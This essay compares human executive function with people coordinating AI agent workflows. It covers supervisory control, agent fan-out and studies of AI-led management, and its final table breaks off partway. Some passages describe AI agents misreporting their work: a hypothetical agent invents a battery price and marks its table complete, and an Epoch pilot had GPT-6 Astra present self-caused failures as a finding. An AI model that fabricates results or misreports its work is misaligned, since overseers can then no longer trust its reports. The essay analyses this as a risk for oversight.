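# Humans as the executive function of AI workflows, and human-AI symbiosis

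## Executive function and AI workflows

Psychologists use the term "executive function" for the mental processes that hold a goal in mind, suppress distractions, switch between tasks and monitor progress. Now that AI systems carry out long pieces of work by themselves, some writers apply the term to people, who they say play a similar role in AI workflows. The AI carries out the steps, while a person sets the goal, divides up the work, monitors it and stops it when it goes wrong. Human-AI symbiosis is an older idea, which the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider and the engineer Douglas Engelbart developed in the early 1960s. In this view, a person and a machine can form a close, lasting partnership in which each contributes what the other lacks, and which improves the person's thinking.

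The executive-function and symbiosis ideas overlap, but either can hold without the other. A manager who reads a summary once a day and approves the next step coordinates machines without being closely coupled to them, while a writer who works through every sentence with an AI system is closely coupled to it but coordinates very little. The executive-function idea relies on a comparison with the brain, so it matters what executive function is and what happens to people who lose it.

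### What executive function is

*Executive Functions* (Diamond, 2013), a review of the field, describes a family of top-down processes that people need when relying on habit or instinct would be "ill-advised, insufficient, or impossible". Using these processes takes effort. It is easier to keep doing something than to change it, and easier to give in to temptation than to resist it.

The psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice developed an influential model of how this control operates. The British memory researcher Alan Baddeley recalls in *Developing the Concept of Working Memory* (2021) that Norman wanted to explain slips of action, such as setting off for the supermarket on a Saturday and ending up at the office. Shallice wanted to understand the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead, and the sometimes bizarre behaviour of people with damage there.

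Norman and Shallice's model has two levels. The lower level consists of schemas, which are routines that practice has bound into single units. *A neurally plausible schema-theoretic approach to modelling cognitive dysfunction and neurophysiological markers* gives the example of changing down a gear: clutch, gear stick, a touch of the accelerator, clutch again. Cues in the surroundings activate schemas, and conflicting schemas inhibit one another until one wins. Norman and Shallice called this automatic competition contention scheduling. The upper level is the supervisory attentional system, which deals with situations that no routine fits. A driver on a familiar road can arrive with little memory of the trip, but Baddeley explains that if an accident blocks the road, the supervisory system has to plan another route. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption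 contexts* explains that this system controls action indirectly, by creating new schemas and raising or lowering the activation of existing ones.

The model explains why a driver who means to turn off for an errand may go straight home instead. She hasn't forgotten the errand and can name it at once if asked. Diamond attributes such slips to a brief lapse of attention to the goal, during which nothing overrides the habit of driving home.

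Norman and Shallice's supervisory system is one box in a diagram. Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000), in *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, looked for parts inside it, using tests of 137 college students. They examined three candidates:

- *Updating* is monitoring incoming information and replacing what has gone out of date.
- *Shifting* is moving between tasks or ways of looking at a task.
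- *Inhibition* is holding back a response that would otherwise come automatically.

No single test isolates any of these functions. For example, naming the ink colour when the word "green" is printed in red takes inhibition, but also reading and colour vision. The researchers therefore used latent variable analysis, a statistical method that extracts what several tests have in common. They found that the three functions were correlated but separable, hence the "unity and diversity" in the paper's title. Diamond's core list is similar: inhibition, working memory (holding information in mind and working with it) and cognitive flexibility. In her account, people build planning, reasoning and problem solving from these.

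The three-component model is less well established than its popularity suggests. In a re-analysis of 46 samples with 9,756 people, also titled *The unity and diversity of executive functions*, Karr and colleagues (2018) reported that later studies had supported inconsistent models, some with only one factor, and that the favoured model changed with age. Baddeley once listed switching among the likely capacities of a single executive, but now thinks that people probably have several ways of switching. The three components are still a convenient checklist for thinking about coordination.

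### Intelligence without organisation

*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes three people with injuries involving the prefrontal cortex who could not organise a few simple jobs. All three scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on a variety of other tests of frontal lobe function.

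The researchers then gave them two open-ended tests lasting 15 to 30 minutes. One required them to divide their time among six easy tasks, switching whenever they liked within a few rules. The other sent them to a shopping street with a list of simple errands, such as buying a brown loaf and finding out what they needed to know to send a postcard. All three patients had severe difficulty, typically because they spent too long on one task. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and poor motivation, and argued that the patients could not return to an intention after a delay when nothing in front of them reminded them of it.

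Standard tests had missed the problem because they rarely leave people to plan for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks, a point that *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* attributes to the same study. The examiner tells the patient what to do, when to begin and when to stop, in effect acting as the patient's executive function during the test. *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox* recounts an early case, an accountant known as EVR, who kept an IQ of over 130 after surgeons removed part of his frontal cortex. He could no longer do his job, and simple chores took him hours. Baddeley describes a patient, RJ, who could produce only one animal name when asked to list animals, yet readily answered "kangaroo" when asked for an Australian animal that hops. RJ had other serious deficits, including dense amnesia, so his case proves little by itself, but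 it shows how someone can have knowledge and be unable to retrieve it until another person asks the right question.

In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) tested 32 patients and 30 healthy people. In one task, participants had nine minutes for three paper-sorting jobs at an imaginary hotel. This was too little time to finish any of the jobs, and participants were told to give each as much time as possible. The clock faced away from them, so they had to remember to check it. The patients did markedly worse, and loss of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) did not account for the difference.

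That is good evidence that competent parts do not by themselves produce organised work, which is half of what people usually take from the errands study. The evidence is much weaker for the other half, that one dedicated supervisor supplies the organisation. The deficits did not follow damage to either of the two brain networks that Smith and colleagues had singled out, and a patient who failed one lifelike task did not reliably fail the next. They suggest that complex tasks have many interacting parts, and so many opportunities for something to go wrong.

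### Agents, workflows and coordinators

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as searching, writing files or running code. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agents with the ordinary use of a chatbot, in which a person writes a prompt, the model produces an answer, and the person decides what to do with it. An agent constructs the prompt, calls the model, interprets the result and triggers the next action itself. An AI workflow is a piece of work divided among several agents, with the output of one feeding another.

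An orchestrating program starts each agent, gives it the material it needs and collects its output. The program may be ordinary code that runs the agents in a fixed order, or an AI that plans the order as it goes. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) includes such a program in its definition of "agentic AI", in which a central orchestrator governs a group of agents that work with minimal human intervention. In Bandara and colleagues' model, the "orchestrators" of multiple agents are people. Their paper is a guide for organisations adopting the technology, and some of its authors work at consultancies, so it offers advice on how to arrange work rather than evidence that work must be arranged that way. "Coordinator" is a less ambiguous word for the person or AI that sets a workflow's goal, divides the work, monitors it and can stop it.

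For example, a city bus company might ask an analyst whether it can afford to replace its diesel buses with electric ones by 2032. She assigns the report to six AI agents. The first searches for tenders, price lists and subsidy rules, the second extracts the figures into a table, the third calculates yearly costs, and the fourth drafts the text. The fifth checks the draft against the table and the sources, and the sixth formats the result for the client. An orchestrating program moves the files from each agent to the next. As coordinator, the analyst writes the brief, says what each agent must deliver, looks at what comes back and can halt the run, but she may never open a price list herself.

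Engineers call her position supervisory control: she directs a machine by setting its goals and intervening now and then, instead of operating it continuously. It takes two forms, which differ in what happens when she does nothing. If she is *in the loop*, the system waits for her approval before it acts, so the drafting agent does not start until she has accepted the cost calculation. If she is *on the loop*, the system acts unless she intervenes, so the draft goes ahead while she watches a log. If she stops paying attention for an hour, the first arrangement delays the work by an hour, while the second may send the client a wrong report. People often use "human in the loop" loosely for any arrangement with a person in charge, so it is worth checking whether a workflow described that way stops and waits for approval.

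### The analyst's executive work

The analyst lets the agents run and changes their instructions, much as the supervisory system in Norman and Shallice's model lets routines run and changes which of them prevail. Both matter most when the routine fails. If the usual tender database has closed, the search agent may return few results, and the other five agents may carry on with them. Someone has to notice the problem and find another source.

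Updating is the component she uses most steadily. She keeps track of what the client asked, which assumptions are current and how far each agent has got. When the client mentions on the phone that a subsidy ended in March, she has to replace the old assumption in her own mind and then find every place the workflow still relies on it: the table, the calculation and perhaps two paragraphs of the draft.

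She uses shifting when she turns from the search results to the calculation to the prose, because each needs a different check. She has to ask whether the sources are the right ones, whether the formula includes the battery's lifetime, and whether the numbers support everything in the summary. A person who is slow to shift keeps reading the draft for style when she should be checking its arithmetic.

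Inhibition covers several things that feel different from inside. The analyst has to refrain from approving a draft just because it is fluent, and from following the search agent into a fascinating file on trams. She must also be ready to stop a run partway through. Psychologists study this last ability with the stop-signal task, in which a person about to press a button must hold back when a tone suddenly sounds. Diamond warns that the task is an unusual case of inhibitory control, and the analyst's situation is harder in one respect, because she gets no signal to stop.

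The patients in the errands study failed at this point, when they had to remember an intention without a cue. Suppose the analyst decides on Monday that once the table exists, she will check that all the prices are from the same year. On Tuesday the table appears and the drafting agent starts, but nothing on her screen mentions the year. *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory* reports that such patients struggle when they could act in several ways, when their surroundings do not dictate what to do or when, and when they must interleave two or more tasks. The analyst works under similar conditions, though she has a healthy brain and can set herself a reminder.

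Learning more instructions can make people worse at following the ones they need. Diamond reports an experiment by the psychologist John Duncan and colleagues in which some people learned the rules for two tasks and were then told to ignore one task for the time being. Those with weaker executive function often stopped obeying a rule of the remaining task, although they could recite it perfectly. People who had learned only that task always obeyed the rule. The difference probably arose because the ignored task still took up working memory. An analyst who keeps six agents' instructions in mind is also holding many instructions she isn't currently using.

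Updating, shifting and inhibition all serve a goal that somebody has already set. In all these experiments, the experimenter chose the goal and the tests measured how well people pursued it. The comparison with executive function therefore doesn't cover deciding what the work is for, a task that some writers also give the human coordinator.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The model of working memory that Baddeley developed with Graham Hitch in the 1970s has an attentional controller called the central executive. Critics objected that it was a homunculus, a little man in the head whose own behavior would need explaining, so the theory explained nothing. Baddeley accepted the description but argued that a homunculus is useful as long as researchers treat it as a marker for an unsolved problem and someone later solves it. He adopted Norman and Shallice's supervisory system as a first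 step, though he conceded that it might be just another homunculus. He then listed the executive's jobs (focusing attention, dividing it, switching it, and linking working memory to long-term memory) so that he could explain each one separately until the theory no longer needed a homunculus.

The proposal that people should be the executive function of AI workflows gives a person the role that psychologists have been trying to explain without one. If Baddeley's programme is on the right lines, the brain coordinates its activity through processes none of which is a person. This is no objection to employing an analyst, but it means the analogy with the brain doesn't show that a workflow needs a person in charge. The analogy leaves open whether programs could coordinate other programs.

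A second difference is how the coordinator learns what is happening. In Norman and Shallice's model, the supervisory system changes the activation of schemas, but they don't send it reports of their work. The analyst depends on such reports from the agents. Suppose the extraction agent finds no price for a replacement battery, enters a plausible figure and marks the table complete. The checking agent then confirms that the draft matches the table. Everything the analyst receives is consistent, even though the battery price is invented. Haque and colleagues list plausible but incorrect outputs as a limitation of generative AI, and conflicting goals between agents as a limitation of multi-agent systems.

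A damaged brain component may also send late or inaccurate input to the others, as Smith and colleagues point out. But a patch of cortex has no assignment of its own to complete or report on. The extraction agent does, and it can satisfy its instructions by reporting "table complete" even if the table is wrong. So the analyst has to decide when to believe her agents' reports, as an editor does with a reporter's copy. She can be excellent at updating, shifting and inhibition and still misjudge which reports to believe.

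## The argument that people will coordinate while AI does the work

Since the analogy with the brain leaves open who should coordinate, the case for a person needs an argument of its own. Supporters rarely set it out in full, but it has four premises:

1. AI can do most of the component tasks in a piece of work.
2. Something must still set the goal, divide the work, monitor it and stop it when it goes wrong.
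3. People will do this, or should.
4. People can do it at the scale the work requires.

If all four hold, a lot of office work will look like the bus report, with one analyst in charge of six agents.

### Who makes the argument

Software engineers make this argument most often, because coding agents have already changed their jobs. *The future of agentic coding* (Osmani, 2026) distinguishes a "conductor", who works with one agent and checks each suggestion, from an "orchestrator", who hands separate tasks to several agents and reviews the results later. To add a feature to a program, an orchestrator might give the server code to one agent, the screens to another and the tests to a third, then come back to three sets of proposed changes. Most of the engineer's effort goes into writing the brief at the start and reviewing the code at the end, so one engineer can run many agents at once. Osmani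 suggests that every engineer may become partly a manager of AI developers, and he imagines small teams managing dozens of agent processes. He adds in parentheses that code review will have to improve to avoid "slop", which implies doubt about whether people can coordinate at that scale.

Alenezi (2026) reviewed 23 studies in *Rethinking Software Engineering for Agentic AI Systems* and concluded that engineers are moving from writing code to stating what it should do, orchestrating agents and verifying their output. According to the review, researchers in this literature see accountability as the part of the work that must stay human. But Alenezi chose the studies partly for their relevance to this thesis, and several propose untested frameworks. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that an AI couldn't do the orchestrating, although it is good evidence of what people in the field expect.

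Thoughtful Technologist's *Humans Aren’t the Bottleneck*, a blog post, answers the complaint that human coordinators slow their agents down. It splits coordination into three layers:

- The *mechanical* layer is passing information between agents and noticing when two of them are changing the same thing. The post agrees that software should take this over.
- The *judgment* layer is deciding what to do about a clash. If one agent changes a database that another relies on, a program can detect the conflict, but someone has to know why both jobs exist before choosing which one to alter.
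- The *accountability* layer is answering for a product that works and still misses the point.

The main risk the post describes is that agents will contradict one another without anyone noticing. In the bus report, the calculation agent might assume that a bus lasts 12 years while the drafting agent assumes 15. Each piece would look fine until someone compared the two.

The post's evidence is that Google's founders abolished engineering managers in 2002 and brought them back within months, after requests from the whole company had gone directly to the founders. Like the errands study, this story supports the premise that something must coordinate. It has no bearing on whether the coordinator must be human, because Google had no AI in 2002 that could replace the managers.

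### Three ways to read "people will, or should"

The premise that people will or should coordinate can mean at least three things. On the *capability reading*, AI can't coordinate, so a person has to. On the *comparative-advantage reading*, AI may coordinate better than people do, but its lead in execution is so much larger that people's time is still best spent coordinating. On the *normative reading*, people are entitled or obliged to coordinate, however good AI is at it.

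It matters which reading a writer has in mind, because different discoveries would refute each one. A better model could refute the capability reading overnight, and cheaper computing could refute the comparative-advantage reading, but neither would refute the normative reading. Writers often switch between readings without saying so. In Thoughtful Technologist's post, for example, the judgment layer rests on a claim about what AI can't do, and the accountability layer on a claim about who must answer for the work.

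### Whether AI can coordinate

The best-known measure of how much AI can do by itself is the time horizon, from the nonprofit evaluator METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

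To complete 27 hours' worth of programming, a model has to split the job into parts, keep track of its purpose, notice when a test fails and try something else. So within a single task, AI already does much of what the analyst does across six agents.

The tasks leave out some of her work, though. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, and compares them to work for a freelancer or new hire who knows little of the background. Someone else has already decided what needs doing and what would count as success. Nobody prompts the models along the way, so they get less help than the frontal-lobe patients got from their examiners, but they are still given the goal.

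METR's time horizons are also less certain than they look. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) compared estimated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's real-world horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam criticises extrapolation from general benchmark scores more than METR's own measurements, but the gap suggests that ordinary work is much messier than test tasks.

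METR also tried tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article suggests that models do worse on such tasks because developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply to something like choosing a research direction, where success is vague or takes a long time to show.

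The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of employees on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when people graded it against that standard, 17 points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. These are serious weaknesses for coordination, which involves sending back weak drafts and telling the client which findings matter.

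*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra evaluated other models. GPT-6 Astra limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A human analyst who saw that many missing answers should suspect the set-up first.

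Neither organisation's results show that this weakness will last. The best models averaged 65% in that October round. Claude Fable 5.2 scored well above that in November, though the two rounds may not be strictly comparable. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Two Claude models also reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre in November.

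Some people already let an AI coordinate. Pawel Jozefiak (2026), in *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex*, writes that Anthropic's Fable model orchestrates his set-up while smaller models do the labour. This is one enthusiast's arrangement, but it is enough to refute the claim that AI can't coordinate at all. The evidence of late 2026 better fits the narrower claim that AI can divide up a well-specified job and keep track of it, but is still unreliable at deciding what is worth doing and which results matter.

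### Two experiments with an AI in charge

Unlike those tests, *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) put a model in charge of a team, though only in simulation. The paper, by researchers at the London company DeepFlow, proposes a "Manager Agent" that takes a goal from a person, breaks it into a graph of dependent tasks, assigns these to human and AI workers, monitors progress, changes the plan and reports back. The person moves from "in the loop" to "on the loop", keeping control of the objectives while the AI handles daily management.

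They model management as a partially observable stochastic game, in which several decision-makers act at each step, each with an incomplete view of the situation, and chance affects what happens next. The full situation includes the task graph, the workers, their messages, their output so far, and the weights the person places on cost, speed and quality. The manager sees the graph and the messages, but it may not see the weights, which can change midway, or the contents of the workers' output unless it uses an action to inspect them. Workers can also have their own rewards, so one may finish its task in a way that harms the whole project, as the analyst's extraction agent did when it invented a battery price.

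The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 as the manager in 20 simulated workflows, including a marketing campaign, a contract negotiation and a university accreditation. The human workers were simulated too. The researchers compared three ways of managing and ran each workflow five times, with at most 100 management actions per run. The average scores, out of 1, were as follows:

| How GPT-5 managed | Goal completion | Keeping to constraints |
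|---|---|---|
| Took a random type of action at each step | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Reasoned about each action before choosing it | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigned every task at the start, then left the team alone | 0.502 | 0.475 |

The manager that reasoned about every step followed the rules best, but achieved much less than the one that assigned the work and then didn't intervene. It was also slow, averaging 46.9 hours per workflow, because tasks waiting on a human delayed everything after them. Assigning everything at the start greatly reduced the time in 16 of the 20 workflows. Masters and colleagues infer that a manager's interventions can do harm. But the results varied with the kind of work. Assigning everything at once did best on action-heavy jobs such as launching an airline, while step-by-step reasoning followed the rules better in jobs with many documents and audits.

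Supporters of the capability reading can cite these scores, since achieving half a goal is a poor result. But GPT-5 is more than a year old, and it planned far more actively than its predecessor GPT-4.1, breaking tasks down 14 times as often. More importantly, no person managed the same 20 workflows, so we cannot know whether a human coordinator would have beaten 0.5. The manager that intervened least also achieved the most, which weakens the case that the value lies in close coordination.

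*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) goes further and reverses the roles by having the AI call on a person as a tool. The system borrows from the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to call on outside programs. The AI has a profile of the person's capabilities, information and authority, based on a questionnaire. It breaks the job into steps and decides at each one whether to act or ask the person. It asks when it needs creativity, judgment, a preference, a private fact or permission for a decision.

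The researchers tested this on 32 people aged 21 to 35. Half planned a trip within a budget and a set of rules, and half outlined a story. Everyone did two 15-minute runs, both using OpenAI's GPT-4o. In one run the AI led and called on the person, and in the other the person led and used the AI as a chatbot with some specialised tools. Trip plans were 87% accurate when the AI led and 73% when the person did. Independent readers compared the story outlines in pairs, and the AI-led ones won 61% of their comparisons, against 37% for the others. Participants also reported less mental effort on the stories when the AI led, but the difference on the trips was not statistically significant.

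This result counts against the assumption that the person should lead, but it is narrow. The tasks were short and the stakes were low. In the AI-led runs, the model also gave people guidance, questions and encouragement, so some of the gain may have come from good questions rather than from the AI being in charge. There was no run in which the AI worked alone, so it is hard to tell how much people's answers contributed. Some participants also felt "carried along".

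The AI's repeated requests to people are more informative than the scores. When planning trips, it asked for their preferences, how to trade cost against comfort, and which plan to choose when several satisfied the rules. Tang and colleagues leave decisions that need human responsibility or authorisation to the person, and Masters and colleagues also leave the objectives to the person. Both designs therefore split the coordinator's job between the AI, which divides and tracks the work, and the person, who sets its purpose and limits.

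### Comparative advantage, with numbers

Even if AI becomes better than people at every part of coordination, economists have a standard reason for thinking that people could still end up doing it. Consider a person who can do 10 units an hour of either coordination or execution, and an AI that can do 12 units an hour of coordination or 100 of execution. For each unit of coordination, the person gives up one unit of execution, while the AI gives up 100/12, or about 8.3. Because the person gives up less, she has a *comparative advantage* in coordination even though the AI is faster at both.

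Suppose a job needs 10 units of coordination in the next hour. If a person does the coordination, it takes her the whole hour, and the AI completes 100 units of execution. If the AI coordinates instead, it needs 50 minutes. It then completes about 17 units of execution in the remaining 10 minutes, and the person completes 10 in her hour, for a total of 27. The two therefore complete nearly four times as much execution when the person coordinates, even though the AI coordinates faster.

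The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes there is only one AI. Suppose the company can run a second copy for $6 an hour. The copy does the 10 units of coordination in 50 minutes, for $5, while the first AI carries on with execution. An hour of the person's coordination is now worth at most $5 to the company. An hour of her execution is worth at most 60 cents, because the copy could do those 10 units of execution in six minutes. She still has a comparative advantage in coordination, meaning it is the most valuable work she can do here. But that doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay her a living wage for it, and a company that has to pay her $40 an hour will run the copy instead.

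How far this goes depends on how scarce computing is. If chips are in short supply, each hour a copy spends coordinating takes an hour of execution away from another job, so the price of a copy rises, and the value of the person's hour rises with it. Her job is also safer if she knows things the copies don't. The analyst heard on the phone that the subsidy had ended, and running more copies of the AI won't produce that fact, though recording the call might.

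The example also assumes that the person and the AI can work at the same time, but in many workflows they have to take turns. A job might have ten stages, each needing one unit of coordination before the AI can do ten units of execution. If the person takes 6 minutes to coordinate each stage and the AI takes 6 minutes to execute it, the job takes 120 minutes. An AI that does both takes 5 minutes to coordinate each stage and 6 to execute it, so it finishes in 110. The person's comparative advantage doesn't save any time here, because the AI is idle while she coordinates.

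She can make up the time by running two such jobs and coordinating one while the AI executes the other. Both would be done in 126 minutes, whereas the AI alone would need 220. This saving makes Osmani's fleet of agents attractive, but it requires her to be ready whenever a stage ends and to lose nothing by switching between jobs, which is a lot to expect of a person's attention. If she takes an hour to reply at each of the ten stages of a single job, the job takes 11 hours. The humans who caused delays in Masters and colleagues' simulation were workers, not managers, but a late approval blocks a workflow in the same way.

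So the comparative-advantage reading is true only under conditions that may not last. Either AI time must be expensive or the person must know something the AI doesn't, and the work must be able to continue while she decides.

### Entitlement and obligation

If a future model coordinated better than any analyst, cost almost nothing and never kept a workflow waiting, skill and cost would no longer be reasons to keep a person in charge. The normative reading would be unaffected, because it concerns who has the right to decide, and skill doesn't confer that right. A patient may refuse an operation that every surgeon in the hospital recommends. Likewise, if the bus company's board wants to keep a few diesel buses for the hill routes, even at a higher cost, a better planner has no right to overrule it.

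The board has an *entitlement* to decide because it is in charge of the money and the buses. The analyst has no comparable claim to run the report, but she may have an *obligation*, because she promised the client work that she would stand behind. As AI improves, the board can waive its entitlement and tell the AI to choose the routes. But even if the AI is better at the analyst's job, only the client can release her from her promise. Thoughtful Technologist makes the related point that people can delegate the execution of a task, but can delegate ownership only to someone able to take it on.

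Many people say that a person should supervise AI because AI makes mistakes. This sounds like a moral argument, but it is a form of the capability reading, and it weakens as the mistakes become rarer. To tell the two kinds of argument apart, one can ask whether the speaker would still want a person in charge if AI were shown to coordinate better.

The normative reading supports fewer roles for people than the other two. It gives them a claim to set the goal and to stop the work, but little reason to insist that they also draw up the task list or watch the log. It also doesn't predict that people will keep the roles they have a claim to, since a company may save money by leaving them out, and a claim alone won't prevent that.

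The argument for human control on principle still depends on what people can do, though not on what AI can do. The board's right to halt the work is of little use if nobody on the board or working for it can tell when the work has gone wrong. An analyst can't keep a promise to stand behind a report she has no way to check. The premise that people can coordinate at the required scale therefore matters as much to someone who defends human control on principle as to someone who thinks people are better at coordinating.

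## What supervising many AI agents involves

How many agents a person can coordinate depends on how much of her time each one takes. The analyst with the bus report spends that time writing the brief, dividing up the work, deciding what each agent may do, watching progress, answering questions, and checking and combining the results.

### From the brief to the finished report

The client wants to know whether the company can afford electric buses by 2032. The analyst has to specify whether the cost includes chargers, what interest rate to assume, and whether "afford" means breaking even over ten years or staying within this year's budget. A colleague would probably ask about anything left unclear, but an agent may pick an interpretation and carry on. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers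 and interviewed 53 of them. One engineer described a "cold start problem". Engineers know a great deal about their team's code that Claude doesn't, and this engineer would rather do the task alone than look for the perfect prompt.

Work is easier to divide when its parts depend little on one another. Anthropic's engineers tended to give Claude self-contained pieces of a project, and tasks whose results they could easily check. In the bus report, the calculation agent needs only the table, so the analyst can rerun the calculation without repeating the search. But every division creates a handover where something can get lost. Six agents working in sequence have five handovers, and if all six can consult one another, they form 15 pairs.

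She also has to decide what each agent may do without asking. The search agent needs access to the web but not to her email, and the formatting agent should be able to change the layout but not send the file to the client. Agents with too few permissions stop for approval every few minutes, but an agent with too many can misunderstand her and delete a folder before she notices. One workable rule is to let agents do anything she can easily undo and require her approval for the rest.

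Monitoring starts once the agents are running. A log entry such as "search finished, 14 sources" shows progress but not whether the sources are good, so she must choose which files to open and when. Nothing prompts her to do this, and the patients in the errands study failed under the same condition. She can set up some prompts herself, such as a warning if the table changes after the calculation has begun.

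The agents' questions do prompt her, but often at the wrong moment. An engineer at Anthropic compared the agents' requests to those of children, who can sound as alarmed when they want a juice box opened as when they are bleeding. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, links this complaint to a paper more than 20 years old by Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues, *Ten challenges for making automation a "team player" in joint human-agent activity*. Two of the challenges are for a machine to have a model of what the people it works with believe and do, and to be able to observe them and work out their current state and intentions. An agent that doesn't know the analyst is on the phone to the client can't judge whether a question should wait. A human assistant who sees her on the call will save a question about fonts for later, but will interrupt if the client is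 about to hear a wrong figure.

The effort of checking work varies much more than the effort of requesting it. The analyst can see at a glance that a chart has no labels, but to confirm a battery price she has to open the tender it came from. Pieces that are each correct may also fail to fit together. If the bus prices exclude sales tax and the subsidy rules apply to prices that include it, the total will be wrong even though each agent did its job. Whoever combines the pieces has to understand all of them well enough to notice the mismatch.

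### How many agents one person can run

Researchers who study how people control robots have a simple formula for this, which comes from the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich. *Neglect time* is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long a person spends on it at each contact. The number of machines that one person can run, called the *fan-out*, is roughly:

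fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each agent runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of the analyst's time. While one agent runs, she can attend to five others, so she can manage six in all.

This assumes that the agents' requests are evenly spaced. In practice, two agents may finish together and then none for a quarter of an hour. If running times and contact times vary randomly around the same averages (queueing theorists usually assume an exponential distribution), an agent that needs her waits 5.7 minutes on average before she gets to it. About four of the six agents are running at any moment, instead of five. Yet she also has nothing to do 19% of the time, because some gaps between requests are long.

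Extra agents would fill the supervisor's idle time, but each agent would wait longer for her. An agent works for 20 minutes after each 4-minute contact, so she can keep at most five running on average, however many she starts. With 12 agents, each would wait at least 24 minutes in every cycle.

Switching has a cost too. If she needs 2 minutes to remember what an agent was doing, each contact takes 6 minutes and the fan-out falls to 4.3. Checking costs more still, and it grows with the amount of work. The table assumes that she needs half as long to check an agent's work as the agent took to do it:

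| What each contact includes | Neglect time | Interaction time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 20 min | 4 min | 6.0 |
| Instructions and remembering | 20 min | 6 min | 4.3 |
| The same, plus checking | 20 min | 16 min | 2.3 |
| The same, with longer runs | 120 min | 66 min | 2.8 |

On these assumptions, the fan-out would never exceed 3, even if an agent ran for a week. With longer runs, she gives instructions less often but has more output to check. Greater autonomy therefore lets one person run many more agents only if checking takes less time relative to the work, or if she stops checking some of it.

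Neglect times are often short in practice. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code. The median stretch of work without human intervention was about 45 seconds. If a person also takes 45 seconds to reply, the fan-out is 2. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Anthropic's figures predate the current models, and many requests are small ones that an agent finishes quickly, but the short median is still a reason not to plan for dozens of agents based on the longest runs.

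### Anthropic's study of its own staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence about people who run many agents. It draws on interviews with 17 employees, employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, a staff survey, calendars, internal messages and notes from hiring interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed themselves were working six hours for every human hour. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) gives a ratio of 19 to 1 for the research organisations.

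The six-to-one ratio compares agent hours with human hours, so it doesn't mean that each employee supervises six agents at once. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the study, the researchers counted 40 human hours per employee per week. For agent hours, they counted interactive sessions, added the hours of subagents (helpers that an agent starts for itself), and left out waits of more than 30 minutes. The ratio therefore represents 240 agent hours per employee per week. Some of those hours may come at night, and one session with five subagents may need only one person's reply.

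Agent hours first exceeded human hours in March 2026 if autonomous sessions are counted, according to Dominguez. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article, puts the change in May.

Agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person, and Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. This could happen when one person supervises many agents. With the 20-minute and 4-minute times above, someone running 25 agents would keep each one running for only 20 minutes in every 100. But an agent also waits when someone running a single session goes to a long meeting. The 80% figure alone therefore can't show whether people were overloaded with agents or chose to spend their time on something else.

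Hochstein objects that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This is a good objection, because an idle agent costs little, and a company that tried to keep every agent running might get a lot of work that nobody wanted. Waiting matters only when it delays something important, and the study doesn't measure that.

The researchers also estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. They converted the output to words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups of departments:

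| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
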